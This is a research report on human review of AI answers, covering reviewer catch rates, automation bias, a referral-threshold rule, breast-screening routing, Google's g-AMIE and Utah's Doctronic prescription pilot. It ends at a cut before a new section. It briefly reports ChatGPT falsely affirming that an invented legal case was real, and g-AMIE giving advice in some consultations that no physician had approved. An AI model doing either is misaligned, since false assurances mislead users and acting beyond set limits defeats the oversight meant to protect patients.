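The meta-analysis "When combinations of humans and AI are useful" found that people with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are relevant to how well people review AI answers. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when the person was stronger (g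 = 0.46).

An update suggests that newer AI hasn't closed the gap. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 results included a test of the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. The margins of error for −0.35 and the earlier analysis's −0.23 overlap, so the update doesn't show that the gap has widened.

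Two tasks from the earlier analysis show that the AI's accuracy doesn't determine whether a person will improve on it. Both tasks came from one experiment, with the same interface and participant pool.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |

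When people reviewed the AI's answers, they fixed 17 more errors than they introduced for every 100 bird images, but introduced 4 more than they fixed for every 100 hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve its results, but doing so is difficult. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool called DocBot that is right in 90% of cases, while doctors are right in 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, then in every 100 cases only DocBot is right in 18 and only the doctor is right in 8. A doctor who overrules DocBot at every disagreement lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%. To improve on DocBot, the doctor must be more than 2.25 times as likely to overrule it when only the doctor is right as when only DocBot is right. That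 is possible if doctors tend to be unsure when they are wrong, but confident mistakes make it harder.

Doctors can also do worse than an AI system by making too little use of it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it. If the physicians with access saw the answers the model gave when tested alone, they rejected a lot of good advice, but some may not have seen those answers because they didn't ask the right questions.

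### Why reviewers miss errors

To catch an error, a reviewer has to examine the answer, notice the error and correct it. The catch rate is the product of the success rates at these three steps. If a reviewer closely examines 60% of wrong answers, notices the error in 70% of those and corrects 90% of the errors they notice, their catch rate is about 38%.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in a federal court in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research, and a colleague signed the resulting filing without looking up the cases it cited. Several didn't exist. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the nonexistent cases was real, and it said yes. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

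The lawyers needed no special skill to catch the invented citations, because a search in a legal database would have exposed them. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of filings with the same problem. These cases show that a professional can take responsibility for an answer without checking it, but they don't show how often lawyers catch invented citations, because no one has counted the ones lawyers removed before filing.

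#### Rare errors

Reviewers find it harder to stay suspicious of a system that is usually right. Suppose a reviewer is suspicious of 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 20% of answers are wrong, two thirds of these suspicions are justified, but if 2% are wrong, only about one in seven is. A reviewer who keeps investigating and finding nothing may start to ignore these suspicions and so catch fewer errors.

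Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened in their simulation, where most of the drafts were sound. Yet 22% of the drafts were faulty, compared with 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammogram experiment and half of the recommendations given to the affected physicians in Pakistan. If people become less watchful as errors become rarer, reviewers of a more accurate system may catch an even smaller share of its errors than the reviewers in these studies did.

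#### Too little time

A thorough check can take almost as long as doing the work. Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to write a reply to a patient. Reading an AI draft takes half a minute, and checking it against the patient's record takes another two. The draft saves only half a minute if the doctor checks it, but two and a half minutes if they don't. If an employer expects the larger saving and assigns more messages to fill it, the doctor has no time left for checking.

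AI drafts can also give clinicians more to read. The scoping review found that drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and that measured time savings were inconsistent. In the New York health system, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response.

#### Lost practice

Reviewers may lose the skills they need if AI does the work they used to do. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually loses the ability to notice a strategic omission. In 1983, Bainbridge made a similar point about process plants. An operator who rarely runs the equipment by hand gets out of practice, but has to take over when something goes wrong.

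The mammogram experiment supports part of this argument, since the most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced. But it compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show whether using AI erodes skill. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers over time and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work themselves.

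#### No independent information

Reviewers can more easily correct an answer if they have a source of information that doesn't depend on the AI. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, a much lower share than in the simulation with patient messages. One likely reason is that a clinician can read the tracing directly. (The study still found unnecessary drug treatment in 10% of cases.)

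People defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review also cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made their diagnoses less accurate than when they worked without AI.

Reviewers in some experiments have had almost no information that the AI lacked. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their AI systems only information that the professionals could also see. In their normal work, recruiters could phone a former employer or ask an applicant about a career gap, and might then correct errors that nobody could detect from six characteristics on a screen.

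### Ways to improve review

Warnings about particular answers can help doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families.

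Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the improvement, because a general accuracy figure is the same for right and wrong recommendations. But the trial tested the two together, so their effects can't be separated. The researchers also planted the errors, which may have made them easier for other models to detect. Models could share some of each other's natural mistakes and mark them green.

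#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who records their own answer first can't simply adopt the AI's reasoning. In the DocBot example, when the doctor and DocBot independently reach the same diagnosis, that diagnosis is right at least 97% of the time. The doctor could then concentrate on the cases where they disagree, about 26 in 100.

The drawback is that the doctor has to diagnose every patient before seeing DocBot's answer, so the AI may improve accuracy but saves no time. This approach also needs direct testing. The logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues didn't test it directly, because everyone answered alone first.

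#### Planting errors

An organisation can measure the share of errors a reviewer catches by secretly adding known errors to the answers they check, then removing any they miss. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The experts in Langer and colleagues' report recommend judging oversight by whether people detect and override wrong outputs.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes a fair number of tests. If a reviewer catches 33 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate for such errors could plausibly be between about 25% and 43%. An organisation also needs to include answers it knows are right. Otherwise it can't measure how often reviewers make right answers wrong, and it may reward reviewers who change everything.

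Planted errors may also keep people alert. In the earlier example, if they raised the share of wrong answers from 2% to 10%, almost half of the reviewer's suspicions would be correct, instead of one in seven. But if the planted errors look artificial, reviewers may learn to recognise them and miss real ones.

#### Smaller workloads

Giving reviewers more time per answer should help most when they are skipping checks, and least when they lack the knowledge to recognise an error. Suppose halving the workload raises the catch rate from 33% to 50%, while the spoil rate stays at 1%. For a system that is wrong 5% of the time, the error rate after review falls from 4.3% to 3.5%, or roughly eight fewer errors per 1,000 answers. That improvement requires paying for twice as many hours of review, which may be worthwhile for prescriptions but not for restaurant recommendations.

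A health system could reduce workload without any downside by no longer drafting replies to messages that don't need one, which would leave clinicians more time for the other messages.

#### Feedback and divided work

Reviewers may improve if they find out which of their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and finds tentative evidence that people and AI did better together in studies that gave people feedback on outcomes. The Bayes factor was 2.36, meaning the data were a little over twice as likely under a statistical model that included feedback as under one that did not. This is weak evidence, but it fits the adviser experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people needed feedback to learn whom to trust.

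EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and clearer guidance on when to overrule AI. Professionals in the study complained that they had no feedback on their performance.

People and AI can also do different parts of a task, so that nobody has to judge a finished answer. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in studies that divided the work this way. Those studies may have differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the better results. The approach is promising when people handle something they do better than the AI, such as questioning a patient.

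### When review creates trust it hasn't earned

In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Sele and Chugunova describe an experiment on how being able to adjust an algorithm's answers affects people's use of it. In autumn 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to use short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could base their predictions on estimates from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources were equally accurate, and the researchers chose estimates that were almost identical.

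When the students had to accept an estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the estimate raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. For estimates from the model alone, the loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust an estimate with a large error, they tended to change it less.

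The students knew little about the people in the profiles, so they may have had no way to recognise a large error. An experienced teacher who knew the pupils might do better. Still, the experiment shows that people can value control over an answer without being able to improve it.

In-Mind argues that a doctor's approval may similarly make patients trust DocBot more without making its diagnoses more accurate. This misplaced trust can do harm. Suppose 5% of a clinic's AI answers are wrong and patients catch a fifth of those errors, so 4% of answers mislead someone. If the clinic adds a reviewer who approves everything, and patients then catch only a twentieth of the errors, the share of misleading answers rises to 4.75%. To bring it back to 4%, the reviewer would have to catch about 16% of the errors without changing any correct answers to wrong ones.

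The main reply is that human review does more than reduce errors. A doctor who approves a diagnosis can explain it, consider circumstances that aren't in the patient's record and be held accountable for the decision. Patients may also find it easier to persuade a person than a machine to reconsider. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers' review failed completely, but the judge could still hold them responsible, and the fine gave other lawyers a reason to check their citations.

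These benefits depend on what the reviewer can do. A doctor who doesn't understand how DocBot reached a diagnosis can't explain it, and one who has no authority to change it can't offer a real appeal. It can also be unfair to blame reviewers for every error they miss if their employer gives them only a few seconds per answer. Unlike the other benefits, knowledge of a patient's circumstances can make the answers more accurate by helping the reviewer catch more errors.

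An organisation can also let people appeal without having someone read every answer beforehand. People are more likely to appeal against wrong decisions, so appeals contain a higher share of errors. If 30% of appealed decisions were wrong, a reviewer with a catch rate of 50% and a spoil rate of 3% would reduce that share to about 17%. The same reviewer would introduce more errors than they corrected if they read every answer from a system that was wrong 2% of the time. But people can only appeal against errors they know about. A rejected loan applicant has an obvious reason to complain, whereas a patient who receives a plausible but wrong diagnosis may not find out until the harm is done.

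## Deciding which answers need human review

Without human review, every error in an AI system's answers gets through. But an organisation that reviews every answer pays for many checks that find nothing, and its reviewers introduce errors into some correct answers. Selective review is a compromise that requires the organisation to identify, before anyone has looked at the answers, those where a check is likely to do more good than harm.

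### The referral rule

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, and L the loss if someone uses a wrong one. Releasing the answer unchecked loses (1 − p)L on average. If a reviewer with catch rate d and spoil rate f checks it first, the formula for the error rate after review applies, with 1 − p in place of e. The average loss is then L[(1 − p)(1 − d) + pf], plus the cost of the review, c. Review is worthwhile when it prevents a loss greater than its cost:

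L[(1 − p)d − pf] > c

Solving for p gives a threshold. The organisation should refer an answer to a person when p is below (d − c/L)/(d + f).

Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss of 100, a review costs 3, and the reviewer corrects 60% of wrong answers but makes 2% of right answers wrong. Review is then worthwhile when an answer's chance of being right is below 0.57/0.62, or about 92%. At 90%, review prevents an average loss of 4.2, which is more than it costs. At 95%, it prevents a loss of only 1.1, which is less than it costs.

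| What changes | Refer if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| Nothing (L = 100, c = 3, d = 0.6, f = 0.02) | 92% |
| A wrong answer does ten times the harm (L = 1,000) | 96% |
| A wrong answer does a tenth of the harm (L = 10) | 48% |
| Review costs twice as much (c = 6) | 87% |
| The reviewer catches half as many errors (d = 0.3) | 84% |
| The reviewer spoils five times as many right answers (f = 0.1) | 81% |

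Higher stakes raise the threshold, but with this reviewer it can't go above about 97%, because beyond that the reviewer would introduce more errors than they fixed, however much was at stake. An organisation that wants to check dangerous answers even when the model's confidence is very high needs a better reviewer.

To see how much the rule can help, suppose that in a batch of 1,000 answers, 700 are 99% likely to be right, 200 are 90% likely and 100 are 60% likely.

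| Policy | Answers reviewed | Wrong answers left | Total loss, including reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 67 | 6,700 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 45 | 7,546 |
| Review answers below 92% | 300 | 36 | 4,480 |

Reviewing everything leaves more errors than reviewing 300 answers, because the reviewer spoils about 14 of the 700 answers that hardly needed checking.

A model can also decline to answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 20, a wrong one -80, and "I don't know" 0. L, the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one, is still 100. With the same reviewer, "I don't know" is best when the chance of being right is below 61%, referral between 61% and 92%, and release above 92%. If the reviewer could write a fresh answer whenever the draft looked hopeless, referral would be best over a wider range.

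### Whether models know when they are wrong

The rule works only if someone can estimate p for each answer. The estimate is usually based on the probabilities the model assigns to its words, a confidence rating it generates, or how often it produces the same answer when the question is repeated.

Overconfidence results in too few answers being reviewed. If a model assigns 97% confidence to a group of answers of which only 85% are right, the rule releases them all, although reviewing each one would cost 3 and prevent an average loss of 7.3. An organisation can correct this by testing the model on questions with known answers and then treating "97%" as 85%. This doesn't correct poor discrimination, because relabelling the scores doesn't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

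Models can detect some of their own errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can evaluate their own answers. Open questions are harder, and the scores Yona and colleagues collected for factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

Selective review may work at one end of that range but not at the other. In the earlier example of a system that scored 0.70 and hedged on 28 of its 100 answers, 89% of the other 72 were right. That is below the 92% threshold, so a person should review every answer. An equally accurate system with a score of 0.85 might hedge on 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. About 95% of the other 76 would be right, and the organisation could release them without review.

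#### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers have been training models to guess instead of expressing uncertainty. Some errors come from the first stage of training, because a model that can't distinguish a false statement from a fact will sometimes produce the false one. According to the paper, these errors persist because of how most tests grade answers. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. A developer who wants a high place on the leaderboards will therefore end up with a model that guesses.

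Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing tests are scored, because adding a few new hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place on the others. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right.

Test scores are probably only part of the cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that developers also train models on human ratings, and that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Using another language model as the judge can make this worse. A company could therefore support the new scoring and still train its chatbot to sound sure, especially if customers prefer that.

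A fixed penalty also teaches a model to use the same threshold for every question, although the right threshold depends on the stakes. A model that is 80% sure should probably answer a pub-quiz question but refer a question about drug doses to a person. For selective review, a model that accurately estimates the probability that its answer is correct is more useful than one that just says "I don't know", because each organisation can then set its own threshold.

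Better scoring is unlikely to remove the need for review. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on at least some possible inputs. The proof does not establish how common these errors must be.

### Breast screening: one reader or two

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Each radiologist may read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, and programmes are short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

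The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a way to reduce the number of readings. It randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening programme to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's findings as they read.

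| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women (first 80,033 women) | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women called back for more tests (same women) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (same women) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women (later analysis) | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The first three rows come from an interim safety analysis described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The difference in cancers found just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so it mainly showed that detection hadn't fallen. The later analysis, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, found a 29% increase in detection and a 44% fall in radiologists' reading workload. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that early detection was useful. The 44% reduction implies that about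 one scan in eight had a second reader, not counting any discussions of disputed scans.

Interval cancers are a better guide to how many cancers the new arrangement missed, because the number found can't show that. These cause symptoms after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, and they make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. The AI group had 12% fewer of them. The reduction wasn't statistically significant, but researchers had designed this comparison to show that AI support was no worse, so it is good evidence that using one reader for most scans didn't cause more cancers to be missed.

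Some cancers still receive low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the software version used in MASAI to past scans from another screening population. The software gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, only one reader would have checked the scans for the other 55% of interval cancers.

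A second reader wouldn't have found most of those cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the scans of 119 women with interval cancers. Only 37 showed visible signs that the original readers might have missed. If the same share held among low-scoring scans, a second reader could have caught at most about 17% of all interval cancers, and probably fewer, since cancers with visible signs are presumably more likely to score 10.

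The same comparison of software versions shows that an update can change what a routing rule does without anyone rewriting the rule. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score was practically unchanged at 44.5%. The newer version had improved on cancers that radiologists were already finding, so a programme that judged the update by those cancers alone would overestimate its benefit.

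MASAI tested the routing and the software's help to radiologists together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The trial also counted cancers, not deaths. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial provides no direct evidence that low-scoring scans need no reader. Software can also add a check to the radiologists' own reading. In a Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This may find more cancers, but it doesn't reduce the radiologists' work.

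### AMIE: advice that waits for a doctor

A system can also route answers by type, without estimating p. Google's research system AMIE interviews patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a version called g-AMIE, which asks questions and prepares notes, a diagnosis and a message to the patient, but withholds individual medical advice until a physician has reviewed the case. This fits the referral rule, because wrong advice can do much more harm than an unnecessary question.

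The researchers used 60 simulated consultations to compare g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians under the same restriction, one of primary care physicians and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Raters preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses and management plans, and gave higher marks to its notes and patient messages after a physician had reviewed them.

g-AMIE mostly kept to the restriction. It withheld individual advice in 90.0% of consultations, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and more often than the primary care physicians. Still, in about six of the 60 consultations the patient received some advice that no physician had approved. Anyone offering a product that promises review before any advice would need to find out how harmful those slips were, because a remark about drinking more water and a remark about stopping a medicine would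 each count as one slip.

Omissions in the interview are harder for a reviewer to correct. The researchers scored how completely the interviewers elicited "red flag" symptoms, which can indicate a serious illness. g-AMIE scored 64.2%, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. A physician who reads the notes afterwards can't see a symptom that nobody asked about. They can go back to the patient with more questions, but if the notes look complete, they have little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

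The comparison may favor g-AMIE, because clinicians don't normally interview a patient while holding back all advice. The quality of the final messages doesn't show how much the physician's review contributed, since a good draft could stay good even if the review was careless. Planting errors in the drafts would help measure the review's contribution. A study with simulated patients can't show whether real patients would wait for the approved advice, or what would happen to them if it came late.

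Because a physician reviews every case, this design saves time on interviewing but not on checking. If consultations became cheap and patients asked for many more of them, physicians would have more cases to review.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) signed a 12-month agreement with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers questions about side effects and changes in health, and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The system can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. In Pew's healthcare survey, most people who were open to AI ordering refills wanted a final human review.

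The plan reduces that review in three phases.

| Phase | When a doctor checks | Length, according to Healthesystems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before each renewal goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| 2 | After each renewal | Next 1,000 patients |
| 3 | After a monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals | The rest of the contract |

Accounts differ on how clinicians will review Doctronic's AI prescription refills in Utah. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, measures the period of prior review by number of patients. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, measures it as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would keep rarely prescribed drugs under prior review for much longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of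 cases in Phase 2, whereas a letter from the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), describes clinician review soon after each prescription.

In every phase, the system must pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

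#### The results so far

Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and a second doctor reviewed the rest. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations, so the second doctor must have approved about two thirds of those the first disagreed with.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because it adds a second opinion only when the first doctor objects, so the extra review can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer method would also send a random selection of approved renewals to a second doctor. The choice of figure could affect how much oversight a system gets. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that in a newer Utah pilot, Nolla Health must reach at least 95% agreement between its AI's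 acne prescriptions and the reviewing physicians before oversight can be reduced. That standard doesn't apply to Doctronic, which would fail it at 91% and pass at 97%.

Nonalgorithmic reports 2,317 refill requests from January to September, citing records that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the broadcaster KUER published. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or under 26%. That share is far below 72%, perhaps because many requests ended before the system made a clinical recommendation. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety.

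If the 13 came from those 600 or so renewals, a little over 2% were unsafe in the doctors' view. Whether that justifies checking every renewal depends on how much harm an unsafe one does. Suppose a doctor catches 60% of unsafe renewals and wrongly refuses 2% of safe ones, and each wrong refusal does a tenth as much harm as an unsafe renewal. At a rate of 2%, prior review is worthwhile if the harm from an unsafe renewal, valued in dollars, is more than about 100 times the cost of a review, or $1,000 for a $10 review. The early disagreements may have been milder than this. In a status note after about three months, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state said that the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious incident.

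None of these results come from autonomous renewal. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every recommendation before it reached the pharmacy. Phase 1 can show how often doctors and the system agree, but not what happens to patients when no doctor reviews the recommendation first.

#### What the system can't see

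Much of the dispute concerns what information the system has. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a pharmacy dispensing record, which lists the medicines a patient has received, with a full health record, which may also contain blood tests, new diagnoses, allergies and a doctor's note stopping the drug. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. A missing kidney test can leave the system's estimate of p in the referral rule high when it should be low.

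The state replies that ordinary renewals often rely on equally little information. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without much individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. The memorandum also cites an estimate that links failure to take medication with about 125,000 American deaths a year, so any decision to require review has to account for the harm from delay. But it concedes that up-to-date records matter most for long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It recommends encouraging patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, while letting them decline both.

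The memorandum says the list of medicines excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes blood tests for several drugs that were on the list. It also proposes stricter rules for sending cases involving dangerous drugs to a physician. Before renewing certain drugs that prevent blood clots, the system would ask about bleeding and planned operations, and a single "yes" would send the case to a physician. The Office wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, removed from the list. Such rules raise the threshold where L is high, and they don't depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty. The state has since dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

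The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's suspension. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a fair answer about Phase 1, but it doesn't settle whether the later phases are safe. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, objects that human review will become "episodic rather than continuous".

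The benefits are also unproven. The state wrote in its note that it had no robust evidence of them yet, because most of the measurements are planned for later phases. The published agreement rates come from Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun a separate review with ten volunteer clinicians. Michelle Mello adds in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that patients who renew without seeing a doctor lose an opportunity for preventive care. To measure that loss, researchers would have to follow patients for much longer than it takes to judge a renewal.

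### Objections to selective review

#### Confident errors escape

Selective review sends only the model's doubtful answers to a person, so it misses errors the model makes with confidence. If the 700 answers rated at 99% in the batch of 1,000 were right only 90% of the time, they would contain 70 errors instead of 7, and no reviewer would see any of them. The reviewers' records would not show these errors either, because the records cover only the answers sent for review.

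The best response is to audit released answers at random, regardless of the model's confidence. A sample of 100 from those 700 would contain about ten errors instead of one. An auditor who caught 60% of errors would find about six, enough to show that the confidence scores are wrong and that the whole group belongs below the threshold.

Audits are much less likely to detect rare errors. If Utah's system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were unsafe, a 5% sample would have about a 60% chance of containing none of the unsafe ones. If an organisation pools several months of samples and finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen answers, it can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, or below about 1.7% if its auditors catch only 60% of errors. But a 5% audit still examines only about 5% of the errors, usually after the patient has received the medicine. Its main use is to correct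 the rule, so the organisation also needs a plan for contacting people who received similar answers.

#### Reviewers see only hard cases

Under selective review, reviewers work on the cases the system couldn't settle. This is more tiring, and they may lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. They may also catch a smaller share of errors in difficult answers than in the normal mix on which their catch rate was measured. If the reviewer in the main example caught only 30% of errors in hard cases and made 10% of correct answers wrong, the threshold would fall from 92% to about 68%. The organisation would then do better not to send that reviewer some of the answers it had been referring.

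Frequently finding errors can also help keep reviewers alert. An organisation can keep most of this benefit, and give reviewers some routine cases, by mixing the randomly audited answers into the same queue without marking them. It should measure catch and spoil rates on the referred cases and send the hardest ones to specialists.

#### Thresholds drift as costs press

Unnecessary referrals are easy to see because a doctor reads each one and can say that it wasn't needed, but errors in answers released without review may stay hidden for months. An organisation that adjusts its referral threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to refer fewer and fewer cases.

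In Utah's pilot, reviewing doctors called 31% of the system's escalations "overly cautious", and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The change may well be justified, since a needless referral delays a patient's medicine. But a looser threshold will also let through some cases that doctors agreed should be held back, and the company should test how many before it makes the change.

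Even a careful company can set the wrong threshold if it doesn't bear the full loss from its errors. In the main example, a company that bore only 20 of the 100 lost to each wrong answer would calculate a threshold of about 73% instead of 92%. It would then release answers with a 25% chance of being wrong, because that would be the better choice for the company itself.

One remedy is to give someone else control over changes to the rule. Two other new Utah pilots need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Nolla must also show that its system has missed no "hard stops", meaning patients who don't qualify for the drug and should be referred to a physician. This is weak evidence of safety if the system has seen few such patients. Even if it saw ten and referred them all, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. Regulators could require a minimum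 number of test cases, including simulated patients who should never receive the drug, and repeat the test after each software update.

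## Legal duties to supervise AI and liability for its answers

The law deals with wrong AI answers in two main ways. It can require an organisation to involve a person in the process, or it can hold a company liable for what its system tells people. The European Union and several US states have passed laws requiring human involvement, mostly for decisions about people's jobs, money or health. Liability comes mainly from courts, which have begun applying older rules on reputation and advertising to AI-generated text.

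### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or judges whether people can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
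- remain aware of automation bias, which the law describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

These abilities would all help a reviewer catch errors, but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that must be caught. It requires the abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and in most cases it doesn't require anyone to check each output. The duty to remain aware of automation bias may also achieve little by itself, since even doctors with 20 hours of training in AI's weaknesses followed errors planted in a model's output.

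The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person wrongly confirmed half of all false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm a quarter of them. The real share would probably be higher, because both people would see the same images.

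An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. The Act also sets other requirements for high-risk systems, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity among them. Article 14, which covers human oversight, is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a developer has met those requirements.

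The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Decisions by a machine alone

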